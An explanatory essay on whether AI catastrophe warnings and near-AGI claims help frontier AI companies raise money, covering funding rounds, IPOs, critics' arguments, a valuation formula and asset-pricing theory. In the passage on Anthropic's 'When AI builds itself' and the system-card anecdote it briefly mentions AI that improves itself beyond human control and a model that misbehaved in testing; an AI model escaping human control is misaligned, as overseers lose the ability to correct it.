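# Do warnings of AI catastrophe and claims of near AGI bring money to AI companies?

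## Background: how AI companies raise money, and the claim that fear helps them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Some of their leaders have warned that AI could kill or disempower very large numbers of people, and some have predicted that machines will match human intellect within a few years. Critics argue that such talk brings the companies money, because investors infer that a technology that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. Defenders reply that investors invest because of the companies' revenue, and that warnings of catastrophe, if they have any effect, put investors off.

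An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would not qualify. The usual wording goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and UW Newsroom's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* quotes a version of it that describes an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently or drastically curtail its potential".

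Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Companies define it differently, and Globaia, which publishes a guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race, notes that there is no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine that could do most paid work could in principle earn a good part of what people now earn. Unlike a warning of extinction, a forecast that AGI is near therefore suggests large future revenue.

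### Why the companies need outside money

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips running for months, and the company pays for all of it before any customer pays for anything. Once the model is on sale, every answer uses more computing. Data centres take years to build, so the companies also sign contracts now for capacity they hope to need later. Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Raises $107B at $1.5T Valuation*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at over $900 billion, about $450 billion of it in data centre contracts running to 2030, and its net loss for the first half of 2026 at $80 billion. (A net loss can include accounting charges that take no cash out of the bank, so it is not a measure of money spent.)

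Hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet that build and rent out very large data centres, can pay for much of this from the profits of their older businesses. Even Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on. They can borrow, but lenders expect regular interest payments and earn nothing extra if the company does extremely well. A company with large losses and a very uncertain future therefore raises much of its money by selling shares.

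### Private rounds, valuations and run rates

Until a company lists on a stock exchange, it sells shares in private rounds. It negotiates with a fairly small group (venture capital funds, state investment funds, other technology companies) and issues new shares to them at an agreed price. That price implies a valuation for the whole company:

valuation = money paid ÷ fraction of the company bought

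OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news item that relays Bloomberg's reporting. If the valuation includes the new cash ("post-money"), the investors bought about 14 per cent of the company. If it excludes the cash ("pre-money"), they bought about 12.5 per cent. Either way, the $852 billion is extrapolated from the price investors paid for their share of the company.

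OpenAI's next round illustrates how a company and its investors settle on a valuation. In September 2026, investors offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). Public investors then sold AI shares heavily and OpenAI scaled back its plans, according to 杨. By early November, the company had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round in which it had originally wanted up to $30 billion (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*).

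At that price, $11 billion buys less than 1 per cent of the company. A handful of buyers negotiating over that small stake therefore set the valuation that headlines reported for the whole company, which is one reason to take seriously the idea that a good story could affect it. But these buyers also got the asking valuation cut by $250 billion in under two months, whatever story OpenAI was telling them.

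When a company has no profit, investors look at its revenue to judge its price. Last year's revenue is out of date for a fast-growing company, so companies like to quote a revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often the latest month times twelve. If a company's monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion in January to $3 billion in December, its revenue for the year is about $24 billion and its run rate is $36 billion. At a valuation of $720 billion, its revenue multiple (valuation divided by revenue) is 30 on the yearly figure and 20 on the run rate. The run rate makes the company look better than it is if December was unusually good or if large customers are about to leave. A high multiple on either measure usually means that investors are paying for revenue that does not exist yet, and claims about the future can affect the price most in such cases.

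### Public offerings

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time. In the United States, it must register the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission by filing an S-1, which contains the company's accounts and its "risk factors", a list of what could harm the business or its shareholders. Companies often file the S-1 confidentially at first, as Axios reported Anthropic did, and publish it later. Executives and bankers then pitch the shares to large investors and collect orders in a series of meetings called a roadshow. Finally, the company and its bankers set an offer price, and trading begins.

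A private pitch leaves a much thinner record than an S-1. Shareholders can sue over a material falsehood or omission in an S-1, so lawyers check every line, and anyone can read it. What outsiders know of a private pitch tends to come from leaks, lawsuits or the investors themselves.

In their 2026 IPOs, SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its first closing price of $97.17 implied about $1.75 trillion, based on figures in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI stayed private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already ruled out an IPO that year, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*.

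### What critics think the fear is for

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, states the claim about investors plainly. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in the newsletter The Batch, he writes that a small number of founders have played up how dangerous their own products might be in order to "gin up investor interest", on the reasoning that anything able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". His claim is narrower than the version others have repeated since. He accuses only a few founders, names none of them and cites no deal. He also lists other incentives, including burdening competitors with regulation, getting attention, posing as the safe alternative and selling compliance services. He adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

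Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), makes the broader charge that utopian and dystopian stories about superintelligence are both marketing that companies like to push. She wrote this in November 2025, according to a paraphrase in Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Slams AI 'Superintelligence' Marketing* (2025). DAIR's web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* mocks chief executives who promise that AGI will bring utopia "any day now" for seven trillion dollars, a price it attributes to Altman.

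Yet Gebru's fuller account of where AGI money comes from, in a paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, attributes it more to funders' beliefs than to salesmanship. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Billionaires who subscribe to these ideologies have put tens of billions of dollars into them. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these beliefs have motivated much of the funding for AGI. If they are right, some funders were already persuaded and might have paid without hearing any public warnings.

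Other critics write about promises of AGI rather than warnings of danger. The journalist Brian Merchant, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that OpenAI had no business model before it released the image generator DALL-E and ChatGPT. Its executives believed that AGI would solve the problem, and they referred investors to AGI in the meantime. The institute's *The AGI Mythology* repeats his phrase that the term "AGI" became "central to their marketing efforts". This is a claim about raising capital, but it doesn't involve catastrophe, and proof that investors paid for the promise of AGI would not prove that they paid for warnings.

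Some critics think that fear sells the product. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and observes that Altman, who talked about existential risk in 2023, now talks about AI destroying jobs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) applies the idea to system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 includes an alarming story from the model's testing but omits the humans' prompts and interventions. The article suggests that a company would volunteer such a story because it may be "the best advertising money can't buy".

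In April 2026, BBC Future published an article titled "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". In it, the linguist Emily Bender called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and said that they distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

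Bender and Gebru had been making the point about distraction for years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" in that call in a statement for DAIR (2023). That summer, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly quote this line in their reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), along with the editorial's verdict that fearmongering narratives about existential risk "are not constructive".

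Some critics think the distraction is meant to hold off regulation. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, point to a huge future harm, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies building AI can control it. His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but did not observe it. That September, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, adopted the language of existential risk and praised the companies' voluntary rules. Some months later, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence is consistent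 with his theory, but also with von der Leyen changing her mind for other reasons. He does not discuss investors. A 2026 article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also argues that stories of dangerous AI hold off regulators.

Ng thinks nearly the reverse, that the companies have wanted more regulation for their rivals. The blogger Karl Bode similarly argues in *Selling You The End Of The World* that executives scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write. This account and the opposing one could each be true of different companies or different bills, but the same warning can hardly be meant both to encourage regulation and to prevent it.

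The question here is only whether such talk attracts capital, along with the researchers whom companies must also win over with a view of the future. Sales and regulation matter indirectly, because sales bring in revenue and companies avoid the cost of complying with laws that don't pass. But evidence that fear moves customers or legislators doesn't show that it moves investors. To show that, four things must be true. The companies must make these statements where investors can hear them. Investors must treat the statements as news about future earnings. They must also raise the price they will pay for the company by more than they lower it for danger, lawsuits and regulation. Finally, that price must be higher than the company could have got by pointing to its sales. In his one-line argument, Ng addresses what investors might infer from a warning and assumes the other conditions hold.

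### The case against

Those who doubt the claim argue that investors now back OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies have paying customers, and that warnings are a liability. Axios attributed Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. It also suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares lower because it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' interests against humanity's long-term benefit.

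*AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear*, published by The State of AI in June 2026, reported that the companies' bankers wanted the fear toned down before the listings. The outlet is little known, so the report deserves some caution. If it is accurate, it counts against the view that fear helps sell shares to the public, although the same article maintains that fear had sold better than any promise in the previous three years. Fear may have affected venture funds in 2023 differently from pension funds in 2026.

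AI companies say their warnings are sincere. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), their leaders see the danger as "a clear reality, not hype", and they work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them. The article concedes that critics will hear hypocrisy or marketing because the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on going faster. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* observes that raising the alarm kept Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in the press, and that they might have believed it too. A warning can be both sincere and profitable, so evidence that an executive means it does not show whether investors paid more because of it.

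## Danger, near AGI, ordinary capability and restraint: four kinds of statement

Critics who write about "fear" or "doom" are often discussing four kinds of statement, and investors have different reasons to care about each.

A catastrophe warning is a statement that AI could kill or disempower very large numbers of people. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes it alongside remarks by company leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

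A near-AGI claim is a statement that AGI, or something equally powerful, will arrive within a few years. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs in millions of copies. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further out.

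A capability claim is about what a current or next product can do or earn, without mentioning AGI or danger. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 can manage software tasks that take a person 12 hours.

A call for restraint is a statement that a company or the whole industry should slow, pause or limit its work. *When AI builds itself* also contains one. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported this as a call for an industrywide pause. Wanting the option to pause is much weaker than wanting a pause, so an investor who read only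 the news coverage would have thought Anthropic was asking for more than it was.

### The deletion test

Executives mix these statements, often within one sentence. A rough way to separate them is to remove the statements about danger and see what is left that would interest an investor.

The 2023 extinction statement contains no claim besides the danger, so any investor it attracted must have inferred the technology's value from the danger, as Ng describes. Without the danger, Amodei's essay would still contain a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and a suggestion that the economy could grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. Investors would want a share of that even without a warning, so if they paid more after reading the essay, the near-AGI claim could account for the whole increase. A call for restraint would appeal to investors least, because without the danger it proposes delaying sales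 and gives no reason for the delay.

The test sorts statements by their content, and it can't show what persuaded a particular investor. A warning might make the rest of the speech more believable or help it get into the newspapers, and deleting the warning would remove that effect too. But the test can identify the cases in which something other than fear would explain the money.

### Altman on the end of the world

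At a conference run by Airbnb in June 2015, Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", then added "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", according to Weinberger's same-day report, *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (2015). *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, in Tom's Guide, gives a longer version of the quotation, in which the companies are "created with serious machine learning", and points out that people who share it usually leave out the part about companies.

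Galef (2015) treated the remark as a blunt statement of concern in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, a post for the Future of Life Institute. TechRadar, however, describes the remark as a joke.

Altman's remark provides almost no evidence that OpenAI raised money by frightening people. He had not yet co-founded OpenAI when he made it, though he did have an interest in great companies because he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Apart from the end of the world, he predicted only that machine learning would produce great companies, and he gave no date and did not mention AGI. By saying "but", he presented the companies as a consolation for the danger, and did not suggest that the danger made them valuable. In the same interview he told the audience that they were in a "mega-bubble" and said that, if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to research on AI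 safety.

Critics have a better example in Sam Altman's remarks at a venture capital event in San Francisco in January 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that the good case for AI is "so unbelievably good that you sound like a crazy person talking about it", and that the worst case is "lights-out for all of us". This time he was running OpenAI and speaking to professional investors. But his claim about the good case doesn't depend on the warning, and it is easy to see why investors might have liked that claim.

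Sometimes the two halves come days apart. According to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI*, Altman told a reporter in 2026 that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and later told the same reporter that there had never been a better time to start a company. The deletion test treats these as two statements, but an investor who read both interviews may well have taken them as one pitch.

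### Job losses, superintelligence and withheld models

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. This is not a catastrophe warning as defined above, although Olson treats talk of lost jobs as a continuation of the same sales pitch. The forecast also implies a product that can do half of all entry-level office work. The harm can't really be separated from the benefit to customers, because employers save the wages that workers lose, and an AI company can charge for part of that saving. Axios expected the big AI companies to gain, along with "the wealthy investors betting on this outcome".

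This is probably the alarming statement from AI executives that would work best in a pitch to investors. Amodei told Axios that critics reply "You're just hyping it up". But in the same interview he proposed a "token tax", under which perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue would go to the government, and admitted that this was "not in my economic interest". That suggests the interview wasn't meant only for investors.

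Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, offered investors superintelligence without warning of danger, so there is no warning to delete for the test. In *CEO Message*, Son (2026) told shareholders that AI would "far surpass human intelligence" and that he did not believe it would replace humans. He hopes to bring about such AI in his seventies, which is too loose a date for a strict near-AGI claim.

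Models that companies hold back as dangerous are harder to classify. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. The Gradient's *OpenAI* attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to the media coverage. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) instead cites "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". These were applications such as spam and fake news, so this was not a catastrophe warning. Withholding the model was an act of restraint, but the same post also made a capability claim, reporting "state-of-the-art performance on many language modeling benchmarks". That claim would still stand if the concerns about misuse were removed. OpenAI later released the full model as the last step of a staged release, noting that larger models had come out in the meantime.

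With Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026, deletion fails altogether. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. That ability is what makes the model dangerous, and it is also what a security team would pay for. (Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards, less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.)

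*When AI builds itself* poses the same difficulty, and it contains all four kinds of statement. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. It forecasts that AI able to design its own successor could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It also warns that humans might then lose control, and asks for the option of a pause. Nolan notes that the company published this while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

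The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls this style of publicity "doom trolling". He compares it to Ford publishing a glossy paper warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that the companies should stop work if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few shareholders.

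The comparison leaves out the reason anyone suspects a sales pitch. Ford's paper describes an ordinary truck with a defect, and nobody thinks better of a truck because it might catch fire. Anthropic's paper describes software that does a large part of an engineer's job, and the loss of control it warns about would come from the same ability that customers pay for.

Newport also says it is "completely possible" to build and promote very useful AI products without any talk of existential harm, which counts against the idea that companies depend on fear. If he is right, a critic who thinks the danger attracts investors has to show what it adds to the appeal of a useful product.

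### Deep hype

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the promise and the danger as parts of a single story. He describes ordinary technology hype as short-lived. Expectations rise, investors hurry in before the opportunity closes, and disappointment often follows. Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, which makes them "nearly impossible to verify in the present". Because nobody can show that these promises have failed, attention and investment can continue for much longer.

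He lists nine uncertainties that keep deep hype going. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and what it will earn. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. He argues that hopes of curing disease and fears of extinction both sustain the hype because they make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable. He thinks venture funds reward this because they look for very large future returns and can go a long time without profit.

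Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is always both near and distant, even though many claims about it give near dates. He cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 gave even odds of AGI by 2028; Altman, who in September 2024 spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days"; and Amodei, who a month later said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Amodei's later writing fits this pattern rather well. In January 2026 he repeated from his 2024 essay that powerful AI could be one to two years away. The earliest date was no closer after fifteen months, but nobody can say his first estimate was wrong, because he had only said "could".

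Other forecasts are much easier to check. The one about jobs has a number and a deadline of May 2030, and Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, has already published relevant evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that McCrory found no material rise in US unemployment due to AI. The rate was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, and workers whose tasks Claude often automates were doing no worse than others, although companies were hiring fewer young people in the most exposed jobs. Amodei's account has changed. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent, but in June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

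Claims about capability are even easier to check. By Anthropic's figures, its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later its best model could complete tasks that take people 12 hours. Someone who invested in 2024 on a promise of rapid improvement could have checked every few months and found that the models were improving rapidly. "Deep hype" is therefore a fair description of promises about where AI will end up, but it poorly describes much of what companies tell investors along the way.

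The paper is theoretical. Belsunces Gonçalves works from "a series of statements and documents" by AGI's promoters, and he shows that they define AGI differently, disagree about dates and sometimes contradict themselves. That vagueness would be useful to someone raising money. But he has no data on investors and doesn't measure whether vaguer or more frightening companies raised more. He writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles" without comparing the dates of the forecasts and the funding rounds. He presents OpenAI's $40 billion round of 2025 as evidence that AGI attracts investors, but OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT by then, and investors may have been paying for that. He also places the March 2023 letter calling for a pause six days after a Senate hearing that actually took place in May.

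### The argument in five premises

In its strongest form, the argument that such talk brings AI companies money adds a premise about size to the four conditions already described:

1. Companies make these statements where investors hear them.
2. Investors change their decisions because of the statements.
3. The net change is more money or a higher price.
4. The danger adds something that a capability claim would not.
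5. The effect is large beside the effects of revenue and product quality.

It is easy to show that investors hear these statements, but much harder to show that they act on them. Altman made his "lights-out" remark to an audience of venture capitalists. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI that same month, but it is very unlikely to have agreed to a deal of that size because of something Altman had just said on stage. Investors may also have made up their minds years earlier, as Gebru and Torres think some funders did.

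The word "net" matters in the third premise because if a warning brings in a venture fund but drives away two pension funds with more money, the company ends up with less funding overall.

The fourth premise applies the deletion test to investors' behaviour. Ideally, a researcher would show similar investors two versions of the same pitch, one with the danger cut out, and compare their offers. Otherwise, the researcher could compare companies that warn of catastrophe with those that don't, and look at how prices moved after each kind of statement.

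The fifth is about the size of the effect, and it can fail even when the other four hold. If warnings accounted for 1 per cent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026, they would have been worth about $8.5 billion. That is a large sum for a few speeches, but the other 99 per cent of the valuation would still need a different explanation.

Weak versions of the argument need only the first three premises. Someone who says that dramatic talk about AI helps companies raise money doesn't have to show whether the promise or the danger attracted the money, or that the effect was large. Ng's version also needs the fourth premise, because it depends on the danger. The claim that fear explains the valuations of AI companies needs all five. These versions are easy to confuse. An investor who paid for a promise of AGI is good evidence for the weak version, but critics can end up citing that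 investor in support of the strong one. The answer may also differ by type of statement, since every premise could hold for near-AGI claims while the third fails for catastrophe warnings.

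## How a warning could raise or lower a valuation

A catastrophe warning tells investors that AI will be very powerful and that it may do terrible harm. The power should make an AI company worth more and the harm should make it worth less, so the net effect depends on which part investors take more seriously. A simple formula makes the trade-off easier to follow:

V = (1 − p)V₀ + p(1 − d)(1 − r)V₁

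Here V is the company's valuation, and p is the chance that it builds transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If it does, d is the chance of a catastrophe that leaves shareholders with nothing, and r is the share of the company's value they lose to regulation or state control. V₀ is the company's value as an ordinary software business and V₁ is its value if it succeeds, both in today's money.

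Suppose V₀ is $200 billion and V₁ is $5,000 billion. These figures are an illustration and do not describe any real company.

| What investors believe | p | d | r | V ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 0 | 0 | 440 |
| A boast, believed in full | 10% | 0 | 0 | 680 |
| A warning, believed in full | 10% | 10% | 0 | 630 |
| Only the danger in the warning | 5% | 10% | 0 | 415 |
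| The warning, and that the state will step in | 10% | 10% | 42% | about 440 |

At the starting point, the ordinary business contributes $190 billion and the one-in-twenty chance of transformative AI contributes $250 billion. Each extra percentage point on p adds $48 billion, while each point on d subtracts only $2.5 billion, because catastrophe matters only if the technology works, which investors think unlikely. A warning that convinces investors of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe therefore does not lower the valuation if it also raises p from 5 per cent to about 5.6 per cent. The critics' theory is strongest in this case, where investors doubt that AI will amount to much.

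A warning is worse for a company's valuation when investors already think AGI is likely. If they put p at 50 per cent, the company is worth $2,600 billion. A warning that adds the same five points to p and raises d to 10 per cent would lower that to $2,565 billion. So if fear ever helped AI companies raise money, it probably helped more when few investors took AGI seriously than it does now.

Danger never raises V directly, since d appears in the formula only as a deduction. It can raise V indirectly by making the company's power more believable, which raises p, or by making customers buy defences, which raises V₀ or V₁. Analysts made the second argument in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), saying that a serious threat makes AI spending necessary rather than optional. In the illustration, if p stays at 5 per cent and d rises to 10 per cent, demand for defences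 would have to add about $26 billion to V₀ to make up the loss. That seems possible for a warning about hacking, because an AI company can sell defences against it. It is much less clear what a customer would buy after a warning that humans may lose control of AI.

The last row of the table shows that losing 42 per cent to the state would cancel the warning's gain. A government that really believed a company was about to build something capable of killing everyone might take much more. According to Axios, some investors already worried that talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake. Governments may also want to tax or control AI that is merely very profitable, so a boast carries some of this risk too, though less than a warning does.

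A general warning about AI also creates a free-rider problem, because it may raise p for every company in the industry, while the company that issues it gets most of the lawsuits and awkward questions.

### Why investors might believe a warning more than a boast

The boast in the table is worth $50 billion more than the warning. If investors believed both equally, a company that cared only about its valuation would boast and leave out the danger. A boast that raised p to only about 9 per cent would match the warning's $630 billion. Ng's version of the argument therefore holds only if warnings are distinctly more persuasive than boasts.

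Economists have a reason to think that warnings might be more believable than boasts. A boast is mostly "cheap talk", a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't easily check. Every AI company would like investors to think its technology will transform the world, whatever it has in the laboratory, so investors learn little from hearing it say so. A "costly signal" is an action that someone without the claimed quality would have to give up too much to copy. In an example from the economist Michael Spence in 1973, employers can take a degree as evidence that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, because less able people find it harder to get one.

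A warning looks more like an admission against interest, which people tend to believe because the speaker stands to lose by making it. An executive who says that his product might kill people invites regulation and puts off customers, so a listener may conclude that he believes what he says. Amodei's remark that his token tax would go against his own interest gives listeners the same reason to believe him.

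Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 per cent of companies on course for transformative AI would issue a warning, and 19 per cent of other companies would. A warning should then raise an investor's p from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent, because a company on course is about twice as likely to give one. Now suppose 90 per cent of companies on course would boast, and 80 per cent of the others would too. A boast should raise p only to about 5.6 per cent, which makes the company worth $468 billion. In this example, the warning raises the valuation far more than the boast does, despite the danger.

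But this advantage lasts only while investors think that warnings are bad for business. If companies learn that warnings raise money, ordinary ones will start issuing them. Once 38 per cent of ordinary companies do, a warning raises p only to about 5.2 per cent. If investors still believe in the danger, the company is then worth $426 billion, less than the $440 billion it was worth before the warning. If they also stop believing in the danger, the warning has almost no effect. Critics who persuade investors that warnings are a sales pitch therefore make them less effective at raising money. Some people already see warnings this way. Axios reported that warnings from Anthropic insiders shortly before the company's IPO prompted jokes on social media.

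Warnings also make poor costly signals. A good signal is harder for an impostor to send, but strict regulation of transformative AI would most hurt a company that was really about to build it. A company with a mediocre chatbot risks little by warning about superintelligence, since it will never build one that the government could seize. Withholding a model has the same weakness unless outsiders can test it, because a company loses nothing by withholding a product that nobody would have bought.

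### Nobody collects after extinction

The formula treats catastrophe as a loss of money, but human extinction would also kill the investors and wipe out everything else they might have bought. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that for this reason markets "wouldn't price in the risk of extinction".

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give a precise version. In standard finance theory, the price of an asset is its expected payoff after multiplying the payoff in each possible future by a weight, M, for how much investors value money in that future. After extinction, M is zero. For two assets that pay Y and Y′ on the same date, the ratio of their prices is therefore:

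price of Y ÷ price of Y′ = E[MY | M > 0] ÷ E[MY′ | M > 0]

E means the expected value, and "| M > 0" restricts it to futures in which money still has value. The chance of extinction cancels out because it lowers both prices by the same proportion.

Investors had a version of this argument about nuclear war in 2022. Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at BCA Research, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear conflict in the coming year at 10 per cent and still advised investors to "stay bullish on stocks". He wrote that, from a financial perspective, they should "largely ignore existential risk". The economist Willem Buiter (2022) disagreed in a column carried by the Daily Maverick. He accepted that nobody can hedge against an apocalypse, but argued that the fair value of a share depends on the dividends investors expect, so a real chance that dividends will stop for ever should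 lower it.

Berezin's advice works for an investor choosing between two shares that a war would make equally worthless, but Buiter's objection matters when the investor is deciding whether to buy shares at all or spend the money now.

Neither of them had to account for a company that might cause the apocalypse. An AI company makes its largest profits in the same futures in which AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, so excluding futures that end in extinction also excludes some of the best outcomes for its shareholders. In the illustration, with p and d both at 10 per cent, extinction has a 1 per cent chance. An investor who counts only the surviving futures should value the company at about $636 billion relative to other assets ($630 billion divided by 0.99), which is only slightly more than before and well below the $680 billion for a company that poses no danger.

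An investor who hears "you can't hedge extinction" and sets d to zero will therefore overpay by about $44 billion. For that investor, a warning raises the valuation as much as a boast would. This may be the easiest way for fear to raise a valuation, though it depends on the investor making a mistake, if a natural one.

Investors also have less reason to ignore the danger of a catastrophe that would leave survivors. If AI killed a hundred million people, the surviving investors would still want money and would regret owning shares in the company responsible. A venture fund that plans to sell its stake in two years has a different reason to ignore a distant catastrophe, because the danger lowers the sale price only if the next buyer worries about it.

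Fear of losing one's job can support the price of AI shares in a way that fear of death can't. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that buys AI shares as insurance. In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share of it, so the household can afford a quarter less. AI shares pay well when this happens. If the chance of such a leap is 1 per cent in each period, their price relative to dividends is roughly double that of other shares. AI agents wrote the model and most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen reports an error in a later result about blocking AI development, but the pricing argument doesn't depend on that result.

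Extinction risk makes this insurance less valuable, because nobody would be left to collect on it. On this account, Amodei's forecast about office jobs could attract money from people who fear for their jobs, while a warning of extinction would deter some of them.

### Should expecting powerful AI raise interest rates?

The formula concerns one company. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that if investors in general expected transformative AI, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise a great deal, whether people expected AI to make them rich or to kill them.

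The argument is that people save to have money later, when they may need it more. Someone who expects to be very rich in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to get money. Halperin, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), compared this to a smaller supply of apples raising their price.

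The simplest version is the Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics:

real interest rate = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1 per cent, σ at 1 and growth at 1 per cent, the real interest rate is 2 per cent. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, the rate would be 31 per cent. Extinction risk raises ρ, because people who might not be alive next year are less willing to wait. A 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to the rate.

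Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, support the half of the argument about extinction. People who know they will die may still save for their children, but extinction would kill the children too. In their model, a family line of constant size discounts the future at a rate equal to the yearly risk of extinction. They conclude that a greater threat gives people less reason to invest in preventing it.

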